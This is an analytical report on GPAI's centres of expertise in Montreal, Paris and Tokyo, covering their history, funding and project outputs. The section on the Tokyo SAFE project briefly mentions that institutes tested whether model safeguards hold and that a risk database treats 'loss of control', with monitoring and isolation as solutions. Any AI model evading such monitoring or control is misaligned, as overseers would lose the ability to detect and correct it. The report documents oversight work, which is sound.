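# The Global Partnership on AI's Centres of Expertise in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo

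## What are the centres, and why does GPAI have them?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body that has brought governments and outside experts together since 2020 to work on the responsible use of AI. Staff at three centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, support the experts by organising meetings, helping with research, handling money and managing the projects through which the experts produce reports, datasets and tools. The centres make no rules, and no government has to act on what the projects produce.

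Each centre has a national host. CEIMIA, the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal on Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit that exists mainly to host the Montreal centre. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, hosts the Paris centre. The Tokyo centre opened in July 2024 within NICT, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. All three receive national funding, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, hosts GPAI's secretariat and merged its own AI policy work with GPAI's in July 2024. Most of the public record on the centres comes from the OECD, the hosts and the governments that fund the centres, so it is a better guide to the founders' intentions than to the centres'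 performance.

The centres have gone by three names. The founders called them Centres of Expertise. The centres had become Expert Support Centres by November 2022, when ministers approved GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), and the secretariat still used that name in a proposal by GPAI (2024) on its future with the OECD. The OECD now calls them Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, though it is unclear when that name came into use. The Montreal centre's French initials have always been CEIMIA, but early English documents use ICEMAI, for International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. By June 2021, the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021) used a shorter English name with the French initials.

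### GPAI's members, principles and original structure

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied work. Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

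GPAI's members share a commitment to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the OECD adopted in 2019 and describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. One half sets out principles for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet and respect human rights, fairness and democratic values. People affected by a system should be able to understand and challenge its outcome. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and those responsible for them should be accountable for how they work. The other half covers government policy. Governments should invest in research, build up data and digital infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change and cooperate across borders. A country that had not adhered to the Recommendation could still join GPAI by endorsing the same principles.

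GPAI's job was to help put those principles into practice, and its founders gave it little power beyond that. Under the 2022 terms, membership creates no binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law. The terms focus GPAI on applications "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and they exclude national defence.

The original structure had a government side and an expert side. The Council, on the government side, held final authority and, under the 2022 terms, met once a year at ministerial level and three times at working level. The experts came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They served three-year terms as individuals, without pay from GPAI, and did not have to be citizens of a member country. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité* (2025) puts their number at about 150 in March 2024. They did most of their work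 in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) also includes a subgroup on pandemic responses, as GPAI began during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A Steering Committee connected governments and experts. The 2022 terms gave each side six seats, but Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* describes five government members and six from outside government. The secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee.

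The centres did the staff work for GPAI's experts. They planned meetings, helped to carry out projects, ran the experts' elections, hired contractors, and received and accounted for contributions. Each year a working group proposed projects, the Steering Committee put the proposals into a work plan, and the Council approved the plan at working level. At least three experts then led each project, and all of its leaders had to approve the result. The centres had to report any significant outside collaboration in advance, and any single member could stop it by objecting.

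This arrangement largely explains why GPAI has centres. Its experts were volunteers, and its secretariat, which the members financed in equal shares, had no part in the technical or substantive side of the working groups. Somebody else had to manage the projects. Under the GPAI terms, neither the secretariat's budget nor the planned common fund for projects could pay for the centres, so the governments that wanted to host them had to pay.

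It is less clear how much of the intellectual work the centres do. In 2020 the founders promised "administrative and research support". Two years later the terms defined the centres' purpose as "operational and administrative assistance", without mentioning research, though they still listed helping with projects among the centres' tasks. The OECD now describes a considerably larger role, in which the centres "design and deliver" applied projects.

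### From a panel to a partnership

GPAI grew out of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024), a set of slides by the Japanese institute NICT on the Tokyo centre's activities, traces the discussion back to a 2016 meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, Japan. The concrete plan came on 7 June 2018, when the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

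The mandate that Canada's Prime Minister published that December described "a global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results". The panel would analyse AI to guide policy, and would produce reports and assessments when its members asked for them. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

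An assessment panel of that kind mostly reviews existing research and tells governments where the evidence is strong and where it is limited. Its value depends on covering a field completely enough that governments with different interests will accept the same summary. A body that runs applied projects might instead build a dataset, test a tool or write a guide for a particular kind of organisation. Each result can be useful on its own without contributing to an overall judgement on the state of AI. Applied projects also each need managers, contracts, partners and money, while an assessment panel can manage with authors, reviewers and a modest secretariat.

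The shift was gradual. In May 2019 the plan was still for a panel that would be a world reference point. *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (Gouvernement français, 2019) listed a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly conference of experts, but no centres. By 6 September 2019, when the Canadian and Quebec governments announced a centre in Montreal, the panel had become the Global Partnership. On 30 October Macron announced a French centre at a conference in Paris. Inria was to operate it, according to a newsletter of France's national AI research programme (Programme National de Recherche en IA, 2019). *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (Science|Business, 2019) instead quotes Macron as saying that Inria would "take the lead in coordinating the French partners", a group of research organisations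 that France had yet to confirm.

It is less clear why the plan changed. The United States at first stayed out because it worried that the group would slow AI development with rigid standards or regulations, and it dropped its opposition only in May 2020. It would presumably have found a body that ran projects and did not set norms easier to accept. But the new name and the plan for centres were public months before the US changed its position, and reporting from the time does not connect them to that change. Japan, which would later host a centre, also hesitated. In November 2019 its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, told Science|Business that Japan was not yet taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment".

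Parts of the panel idea remained in how GPAI described itself. Under its 2022 terms, GPAI was still to assess the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", wording very close to the IPCC's description of its own role. On its former website, GPAI also still hoped to be a global reference point, though only "for specific AI issues". But its members built a structure for running projects, with yearly work plans, project leads and support centres.

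### Montreal and Paris

The two original centres divided the working groups between them. Montreal took responsible AI and data governance; Paris took the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The joint Canada-Quebec announcement, in *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched* from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, set out this division in June 2020. The division still held in March 2024. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, co-chaired the group on responsible AI. The centres also shared the planning of the experts' annual plenary meeting, which Montreal hosted for the first time in December 2020.

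NICT says the Paris centre opened in June 2020 and the Montreal centre in July. But in Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020), Quebec's minister of international relations, Nadine Girault, said that the Montreal centre was starting operations on 15 June, the day of GPAI's launch. July fits the practical start better, because Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020), dated 9 July, announced an interim director, Jacques Rajotte, and a first board meeting on 13 July.

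The two centres have little in common in legal form. CEIMIA is a non-profit with its own board and members. Montréal International, the agency that promotes the city to investors and international organisations, led its creation. The July 2020 announcement named five people to the board alongside Rajotte, including one Quebec and one federal government official. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute's Executive Director- Ashley Casovan Elected to CEIMIA Board* describes a board elected later as CEIMIA's first international one. That board had six seats divided equally between national and international members, one for an international organisation, and two that the federal and Quebec governments filled. Its chair, Marc-Étienne Ouimette, worked on AI policy for Amazon and still held both positions in March 2024. By then CEIMIA had 19 member organisations from government, business,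 universities and civil society. CEIMIA's *Team and careers* page now lists seven directors, none with a title in either government.

The Paris centre is a unit of Inria, a French state research institute, and the available documents mention no separate board or membership. According to an Inria job notice, the centre is part of the institute's AI Programme, which coordinates research, technology transfer and policy support under a mission from the French state.

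CEIMIA can take grants and sign contracts in its own name, and it runs projects outside GPAI, but it has to find new funding when its founding grants run out. The Paris centre has the backing of Inria, a national institute, but less freedom to choose its own direction because its staff and budget depend on the priorities of Inria and the state. GPAI's Council could give direction to both centres but did not fund either.

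The Montreal centre's first funding commitments were up to C$10 million over five years from the federal government and C$5 million from Quebec, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). The federal money may not all have been for the centre, because in 2021 the Government of Canada described it as supporting CEIMIA's activities "and those of GPAI".

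Quebec announced its grant in March 2018, three months before Trudeau and Macron proposed the panel. The grant was meant to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one to the city, so the centre grew out of local ambition as well as the wish for international cooperation. The 2019 announcement also asked the centre to study how to strengthen the country's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and Girault welcomed it as a way to increase Quebec's influence. A memorandum between the two governments, modelled on their agreement about UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, allowed Quebec to take part in GPAI's activities and recommend experts for its working groups.

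The sources consulted give no comparable figure for Paris. The French account of the launch, FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, names Inria and its two working groups but gives no budget. In June 2020 Science|Business reported that the contributions of members other than Canada were "still to be revealed". France had earmarked €1.5 billion for its national AI strategy between 2018 and 2022, but the announcements do not specify what share, if any, went to the centre. French audit reports may contain the figure needed to compare the two centres' costs.

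## What did Montreal and Paris produce before the OECD integration?

Between 2020 and 2024, the Montreal and Paris centres supported projects that produced mostly reports and practical guides, along with a technical demonstration and a website that matched small firms with AI suppliers. In the best-documented projects, outside institutes did much of the research under contract, and GPAI's volunteer experts steered it. The centres provided staff and the initial funding.

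### How a project ran

The working group on data governance began its first two projects in early 2021. According to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021), the group's experts published seven concept notes and then combined parts of them into these projects, one on data trusts and one on data justice. Under the 2022 terms, the Steering Committee could change a group's proposals before they went into the annual work plan, but had to consult the group first.

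CEIMIA gave both projects seed funding, enough to hire a contractor and start work. For the data trusts project, GPAI used an independent evaluation panel, which chose the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The panel's independence mattered because one of the working group's two co-chairs, Jeni Tennison, was a vice-president of the Open Data Institute. The data justice work went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

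The group and the centre then looked for partners to pay for a larger version. The British government's Office for AI agreed to fund both projects, and the co-chairs asked for more partners in their 2021 report. The contractors presented interim results at GPAI's summit in Paris that November and invited comments before finishing their reports.

Governments approved the plan of work but not the results. The reports carry a notice that they reflect the experts' personal opinions, and for at least one Paris project, the working group itself agreed to publish the report. A GPAI report from this period is therefore not evidence that any member government agreed with it.

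### CEIMIA's totals

CEIMIA's *Activity Report* counts 28 projects and 50 deliverables up to 31 March 2024, and classes 34 of the deliverables as applied. These totals cover more than its work for GPAI, because they include CEIMIA's own projects, such as one on making French-language cultural content easier to find online. CEIMIA put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into the projects, an average of about C$125,000 per project.

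It also reports more than C$7.7 million in additional funding, which is about C$2.20 for every dollar of seed money. But the items it lists add up to about C$8.6 million, which would raise that figure to almost C$2.50.

| Source | Amount (C$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.3 million | Data justice and data trusts |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million over three years | A database to support carbon neutrality |
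| Singapore | 1.5 million | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Centres of excellence in four countries | 584,000 | Collaborative partnerships |
| Philanthropic donations | 475,000 | Various projects |
| International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body | 435,000 | Projects for low- and middle-income countries |
| Source not named | 200,000 | French-language content online |

The reason for the difference is unclear. CEIMIA may have counted only part of the three-year British grant in its total.

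The UK and Singapore account for about 80% of the listed money, so CEIMIA's fundraising depended heavily on two governments. The ratio also does not show how much of the money was new. Some British funding supported work by British institutes, which the government might have paid for anyway.

The accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton audited CEIMIA's financial statements for the year to March 2024 and found that they presented its finances fairly. That opinion does not cover CEIMIA's counts of deliverables and partnerships.

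### Data trusts and data justice

A data trust is an organisation that manages data for the people it comes from and has a legal duty to act in their interests. GPAI's experts wanted to help create working trusts, and began by finding out what already existed. Aapti and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 organisations that were building or running similar projects, as well as individual researchers. They found much optimism about data trusts, but also many open questions about how to run one. Europeans and North Americans seemed to be behind many of the pilots. Some projects were meant to encourage people to share data for the public good and others to earn a return, so they adopted different forms of governance.

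Aapti also reviewed the law in 11 jurisdictions and assessed how ready each was for data trusts. It concluded that a country needs rights over data, agreements for sharing it, and a way to create fiduciary duties (legal duties to act for someone else's benefit). The comparison was difficult because trust law belongs mainly to the common-law tradition of countries such as the UK. A country with a civil code might need a different legal form to achieve the same result.

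The group planned to follow this with practical toolkits and a feasibility study of data trusts for climate projects, and it published a report on climate in March 2022. By the end of that year, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, it was looking at ways of managing data "with a wider lens than data trusts". The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists two results from October 2023: a pilot study in Cameroon of data about people displaced by climate change in the Lake Chad Basin, and a framework for judging whether an institution that holds data is trustworthy. The original aim was to create a data trust, but none of the listed titles describes one in operation.

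Data justice is a broader idea than earlier work on data ethics, which concentrated on privacy, security and individual rights. Researchers on data justice also ask who appears in the data, who benefits from it and who has the power to decide how others use it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021) argued that data justice research had relied too much on Western ideas and paid too little attention to the history behind present inequalities. It was organised around six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

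The researchers reviewed the literature, catalogued more than 75 organisations working on data justice and wrote guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The guides consist mainly of questions. Those for policymakers include how differences in money and technical capacity affect which countries can take part in negotiations over data, and those for developers include whether a dataset fairly represents the people it describes. The questions for communities are meant to help people challenge discriminatory uses of data.

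Twelve partner organisations, representing low- and middle-income countries, were to test the guides through 12 workshops and 120 interviews between November 2021 and March 2022. The research team says in the AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice* that it met those targets. The work also led to 12 reports on how the principles might apply in particular places. But the guide for policymakers, the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), came out on 22 March, the month the tests were due to end, which left little time to revise it in response to the partners' findings.

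Because the project was so large, a count of deliverables is a poor measure of output. Nine of the twelve publications that the OECD lists for the data governance group in 2022 are about data justice. The list for 2024 includes French and Spanish versions of the guide for communities as separate items.

### The privacy demonstration with Singapore

Privacy-enhancing technologies let organisations learn from data without disclosing it. A hospital might, for example, contribute to a joint statistical model without showing its patients' records to anyone else. On 1 June 2022 CEIMIA signed an agreement with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, to demonstrate these technologies in a real AI application. According to IMDA (2022), the partners would commit their expertise, including that of Singapore's new Digital Trust Centre. They hoped to produce practical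 guidance for developers and contribute to international standards.

The partners chose data from past pandemics as their test case and examined how organisations could use the technologies to share such data and prepare for future outbreaks. They published a demonstration report in November 2023. The OECD writes that the key findings "highlight the importance of circulating data via confidential and trustworthy channels". This is closer to the project's motivation than to a technical result, and CEIMIA itself calls the work an introductory demonstration.

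Singapore's C$1.5 million contribution is still a strong sign of interest from a member government. IMDA's *What are Privacy Enhancing Technologies?* also lists the demonstration as a case study for its "sandbox", a programme in which companies try out the technologies. The listing is evidence that the results spread beyond CEIMIA, though only to the partner that had helped to pay for them.

### A proposal on AI-generated content

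GPAI's experts made one proposal that was much closer to regulation. In 2023 a group of them argued that any organisation developing a foundation model for public use should first have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting what the model produces. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The organisation would also have to offer a public tool that anyone could use to check whether the model had generated all or part of an item. The OECD's *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2025) is a later posting of their paper. Yoshua Bengio of Mila and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, co-wrote *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* with Eyers, Trotman and others.

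The proposal came from GPAI's project on social media governance. That project was part of the working group on responsible AI, which the Montreal centre supported, so the centre can take some credit for the result.

Its effect on law is harder to establish. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that it can be detected as artificial. This resembles the GPAI proposal, which went further by making a public detection tool a condition of release. It is unclear whether the paper influenced the Act.

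### Paris: AI at work

The Paris centre's main project on the future of work collected examples of AI systems used in workplaces. Its researchers asked why an organisation had adopted a system, whether workers had helped design it, how people interacted with it, how the designers had dealt with ethics, and what had happened to jobs. At first some respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves, but their answers were often too poor to use, so the project moved to interviews, which lasted 75 minutes on average.

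In 2021 the working group recruited five doctoral students to do eight interviews each in the respondents' native languages, then transcribe and translate them. It hoped to recruit about 20 more in 2022. Students later joined in Japan and Mexico as well as Europe and Canada. The OECD counts three generations of students and two reports on their observations.

The size of the collection is uncertain. GPAI's *AI observatory at the workplace* (2021) gives both 54 and 80 as the number of cases in 2020, and 110 for 2021. Adding the students' 40 planned interviews to either 2020 figure does not give 110.

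Most of the cases were trials that organisations had set up to see whether an AI system would work. The trials usually met their goals, yet the organisations took very few of them further. The pandemic was one reason. The interviews also pointed to problems that the trials had not tested:

- In a yogurt factory, a robot arm took over repetitive laboratory tasks, but no department wanted to be responsible for its mistakes. The quality manager eventually agreed to be. The factory still kept the robot in a separate area, because the safety certification did not cover working beside people.
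- At an aircraft company, an AI system was meant to cut the adjustments needed to fit a door from about ten to two. Skilled workers realised that managers could then give the job to anyone. During the test they continued on paper and used the system only 10 to 20% of the time.
- One company's chatbot relied on an employee to write answers to questions it could not handle. When that employee left, the replacement lost interest in the task, the chatbot's performance fell and the company closed it.

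The experts concluded that organisations should judge a trial on more than technical performance, and should consider from the start how the system would affect the organisation, people's values and their everyday work. The cases make this useful advice concrete, but they cannot show how common each problem is. The experts found cases through their own networks, and 74% of those in the 2020 catalogue came from Western Europe or North America. Few of the people they interviewed in 2021 used the systems themselves, partly because project managers controlled what outsiders heard about the trials. GPAI therefore described the findings as "far from being definitive conclusions".

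Two related projects built on the collection. AI for Fair Work turned the OECD's principles on AI into standards for employers. The AI Living Lab, which began in 2022, was meant to publish the workplace cases and compare them with those standards, according to the OECD's *AI Living Lab Report* (2025).

LaborIA, a French laboratory on AI and work, studied similar questions but did not begin as a GPAI project. France's labour ministry announced it in November 2021 as an agreement with Inria (ministère du Travail, 2021). The ministry would fund it for five years and Matrice, an innovation institute, would run it. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, said the work was consistent with commitments made under GPAI, but the announcement gave GPAI no formal role. By January 2026, according to *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026), LaborIA belonged to a network of research laboratories that the Paris centre runs,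 but this does not make its earlier research a GPAI output.

### Paris: AI in small firms

The working group on innovation and commercialisation wanted to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025) identified three obstacles: firms had trouble finding suppliers they could trust, did not know what AI could do for them, and lacked guidance on how to adopt it. In response, the group created the AI4SME portal, a website where firms could test their readiness for AI, look through examples and contact suppliers. Suppliers had to register, take a test of their own and be interviewed before the portal listed them.

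France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tried the portal for three months from mid-June 2022. Tan (2022) reports in *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs* that 63 suppliers registered and 47 completed an interview, but only 29 got a profile on the site. Fifty-three small firms took the readiness test. Participation varied widely between countries, with 15 supplier profiles for France and one for Poland.

Most of the small firms that gave feedback liked the portal. Three-quarters could find examples of AI use, and about eight in ten thought the readiness test was helpful. But the test results came without advice on what to do next, and the search engine matched only exact words, so a firm searching for "vehicle" could miss examples about cars. Suppliers complained that registration took too long and involved too many steps.

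These results come from a small group. Tan counts 23 feedback forms from small firms and 13 from suppliers, although the published percentages fit 24 and 17 responses better. The trial was also not very independent. Tan worked under contract for Inria and came from AI Singapore, as did Laurence Liew, who co-led the project and co-chaired the working group. Tan nevertheless reported the criticism in detail.

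The larger limitation is that the trial measured how easy the portal was to use. Its participation figures do not show whether any firm hired a supplier it found there or adopted AI as a result, which was the project's purpose.

### Did anyone use the results?

The clearest evidence of demand is that the UK and Singapore paid for more work after seeing early plans or results. Governments do not usually spend millions of dollars on projects they consider worthless, but funding a guide does not show that a government used it to change policy.

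GPAI's experts were not satisfied with the response from governments. In the 2022 annual report their chair, Joanna Shields, wrote that it was vital for members to "translate the research herein into practical action". The experts' main recommendation was that governments adopt projects from the 2023 work plan, either by joining the groups that steered them or by helping to expand them. This suggests that governments were not already adopting the results routinely.

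The centres responded in part by involving governments earlier. In September 2023 they held the first Innovation Workshop, where officials and experts drafted project ideas together. CEIMIA also expected a third centre to help all of them reach more national AI organisations and improve how they distributed their tools and taught people to use them.

CEIMIA says that it met or exceeded its performance and impact indicators, which include the adoption of its outputs, contributions to knowledge and training. But CEIMIA made these assessments itself, and some of the other indicators concern publicity, such as its number of social media posts and followers. Stronger evidence would be a ministry that changed a rule because of the data justice guides, or a small firm that found its AI supplier through the portal.

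## Why was a Tokyo centre added, and what did it deliver?

Japan proposed a third centre in 2023 so that GPAI could run more projects on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and other content. The centre's first project, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), led to two reports and an online database. The project described many safety measures but did little to establish which of them work.

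### From Hiroshima to Tokyo

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process after its leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October the leaders welcomed its main results, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One principle is that developers should share information about incidents, safety risks and dangerous capabilities with each other, governments and researchers. The G7 and the OECD later added a framework for companies to report voluntarily how they manage risks.

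Principles like these don't specify how a company should test a model or which safeguards it should choose. GPAI already had a structure for practical projects, and in October the G7 leaders called on their ministers to cooperate with GPAI on more such projects. Japan then went further and proposed a new centre. It was well placed to do so because it chaired GPAI from November 2022 to December 2023, according to *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), an announcement by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC).

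On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers welcomed projects on generative AI, including those that the Tokyo centre would support, although GPAI's ministers had not yet approved the centre. They did so on 13 December, at a meeting in India.

The centre, the first in Asia, opened at NICT on 1 July 2024. Its secretary general, Yuko Harayama, is an economist and former OECD deputy director who had also advised the Japanese government on science policy. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) gives the centre the same support role as the older two and adds the aim of gathering evidence for policy on generative AI. Neither NICT nor the ministry included a budget in its announcement.

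NICT gave two reasons for hosting the centre. First, it does AI research itself, so it could offer GPAI technical expertise that the existing centres lacked. That may be true of CEIMIA, but Inria is also a national research institute. Second, contact with GPAI's experts would keep NICT and other Japanese AI researchers in touch with international developments. Japan would therefore benefit from the centre even if its projects had little effect elsewhere.

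### How SAFE worked

GPAI's members put SAFE into their 2024 work plan and agreed that Tokyo would support it. NICT's *SAFE Project* sets out three steps:

1. **Identify:** map all initiatives and companies working on AI safety solutions.
2. **Assess and coordinate:** judge whether those solutions are effective and feasible, and arrange for the people behind them to work together.
3. **Deploy:** present solutions to GPAI's members and international partners.

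The experts divided the work into three tracks. Inma Martinez led the first two, which covered the technical safety of large language models and the governance of their data. Cyrus Hodes led the third, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Martinez and Hodes had both argued for the project since late 2023.

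The centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to take part, and 18 joined. It is unclear how many applied or how the centre chose among them. The 18 experts first met as a full group on 10 October 2024 and held seven working group meetings after that. NICT says the project finished its work at the end of the year, which gave the experts less than three months to carry out an ambitious plan.

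Writing and publication took longer. Martinez and Hodes's teams presented results in Paris in February 2025, and the two reports came out on 3 September, according to NICT's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). Both carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and that they should not be taken to reflect members' positions. The stated reason is that GPAI planned the reports before it joined the OECD. NICT had earlier written that the reports were going through "the necessary approval processes" at both organisations, but this may have meant only permission to publish. The reports have no more official backing than the earlier ones from Montreal and Paris.

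### The report on technical trustworthiness

The first two tracks produced a joint report. Its most useful part is a comparison of the public bodies that test advanced AI or supervise its use. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, describe five of them:

| Body | Powers over companies | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Relies on developers to share their models | Tests advanced models with its own technical staff |
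| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No regulatory powers; makes voluntary agreements | Evaluates models and helps develop standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | None listed | Publishes guides to safety evaluation and coordinates work across ministries |
| Spain's AI supervision agency | Can inspect companies and penalise them | Enforces rules, gives advice and runs training |
| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models, request information and impose sanctions | Implements the EU's AI Act |

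Cortés and colleagues worry that, as these bodies multiply, companies may open their models only to those that can legally require it. They also see the American body as vulnerable because it began under an executive order, depends on yearly budgets and needs the goodwill of the companies it tests. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the body's name and redefined its mission.

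The best example of voluntary testing that Cortés and colleagues give is the British and American institutes' joint testing of two models before release. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes tested biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. For OpenAI's o1, they left out the safeguards, and Cortés and colleagues note that the institutes did not explain why. The institutes described the Claude tests as a partial assessment made in limited time.

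Cortés and colleagues nevertheless call the British and American approach "the most appropriate and rewarding", but offer little evidence for this. They did not compare what the different bodies found or check whether any company changed a model as a result, and their own concern about access is a reason to doubt the conclusion.

The report makes eight recommendations, although its foreword refers to ten. The most specific is about incident reporting. Engineers record how often each part of an aircraft or nuclear plant fails and how long it usually works between failures. Cortés and colleagues want similar records for AI systems, detailed enough to show whether a fault came from the data, the model, the software, the computing environment or a person. Such records would be more useful to a developer than a general database of harmful events.

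The report also recommends that the safety institutes treat bias and human rights as part of safety, and that their international network be strong enough to survive a change of policy in any one country. It calls for industry standards that would make AI more reliable.

The remaining four recommendations are much broader. One is that democratic governments may have to enforce rules on social media more strictly. Another is that they should challenge companies to stop developing agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision. The third is that human creativity should be protected as a human right. The fourth is that AI safety should be the foundation of future society, but it does not specify any action. Most of the four do not seem to follow from a study of how to test language models.

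The technical content is thin for a project on technical safety. The summary lists five ways of checking a model, such as studying its internal processes and attacking it to see whether its safeguards hold. But the chapter on technical safety is mainly about detecting AI-generated content. A provider could build a hidden watermark into everything its model produces, or keep a private log of the output and search it for a match whenever someone submits a text. The chapter on data governance is mostly about incident reporting.

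Cortés and colleagues say that GPAI's earlier proposal on detection led to additions to the EU's AI Act, after the proposal's authors talked to officials and members of the European Parliament. They also say that a US Senate committee discussed the proposal at a hearing where two of its authors gave evidence. This is a participant's account, because Alistair Knott worked on both the proposal and the SAFE report. Confirming the effect on the Act would take evidence from the EU's side, such as drafting records.

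The report also needed better editing. The foreword dates the February 2025 Paris summit to 2024, and a footnote for an argument by Taddeo and colleagues leads to a different paper. A September 2025 addendum presents the instability of generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, as a major obstacle to training, but this part of SAFE is about large language models, which work differently.

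### The database of risks and solutions

The third track produced a database that links AI risks to ways of reducing them. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes how the researchers reviewed academic papers, company reports and existing databases, sorted the risks into categories and wrote a short article on each risk or solution. The broadest categories are misuse, harmful side effects on society and loss of control.

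Every article follows a template. An article on loss of control, for instance, should define the risk, explain what makes it more likely, and link to related risks and possible solutions. It should also carry tags for the type of harm, the stage at which it might occur and the kind of AI involved. *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's website, mentions two solutions for this risk: monitoring a system for unusual behaviour, and automatically isolating one that behaves in a worrying way. An article on isolation should explain the method, the tools available for it and its known limitations. Hodes and Corruble describe the template in detail but reproduce no finished entry, so their report gives little basis for judging how good the articles are.

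They also want the database to show where solutions are missing. If a risk has no solution attached, a government or funder could pay for research on it. This is a good idea, but it works only if the database is nearly complete. Hodes and Corruble say that limited resources forced them to choose what to include, so a gap might mean either that nobody has found a solution or that nobody has written the article.

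#### Who made it

Organisations outside the Tokyo centre did much of the work. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai led the project's execution. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, was the lead research agency and ran the literature review. Apart Research and a Beijing institute for AI safety also contributed. MBRSG, the Tokyo centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project. Hodes and Corruble credit Tokyo with "strategic guidance and support".

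This arrangement brought in institutions from the United Arab Emirates and China, neither of which was among GPAI's 29 members in June 2024. It also makes the Tokyo centre's own contribution harder to identify. MBRSG had expanded the original SAFE proposal into its own project, Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), and offered the resulting map to GPAI and the Tokyo centre.

Hodes co-led SAFE for GPAI and leads GRASP at MBRSG, so he was on both sides of that offer. He is also a partner in a fund that invests in responsible AI, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Cyrus Hodes*. One stated use of the database is to help investors find opportunities in AI safety. There is no evidence that his investments affected the database's content, but the report should have disclosed them.

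#### How large and how reliable it is

Published figures for the database differ. Hodes and Corruble count about 80 articles on risks and solutions together. At the launch in February 2025, the technology news site ITEdgeNews reported more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. Both counts could be correct if one article can cover several solutions. NICT's *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025) adds that the solutions came from over 500 organisations. In their summary, Hodes and Corruble also promise a database of organisations and researchers, but a later chapter lists this information as still to be added.

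The SAFE report's claim to provide the first comprehensive map of AI safety solutions is difficult to assess. In July 2025, before the report came out, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) presented a database of 831 measures from 13 documents. In April 2026, the same group released a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side.

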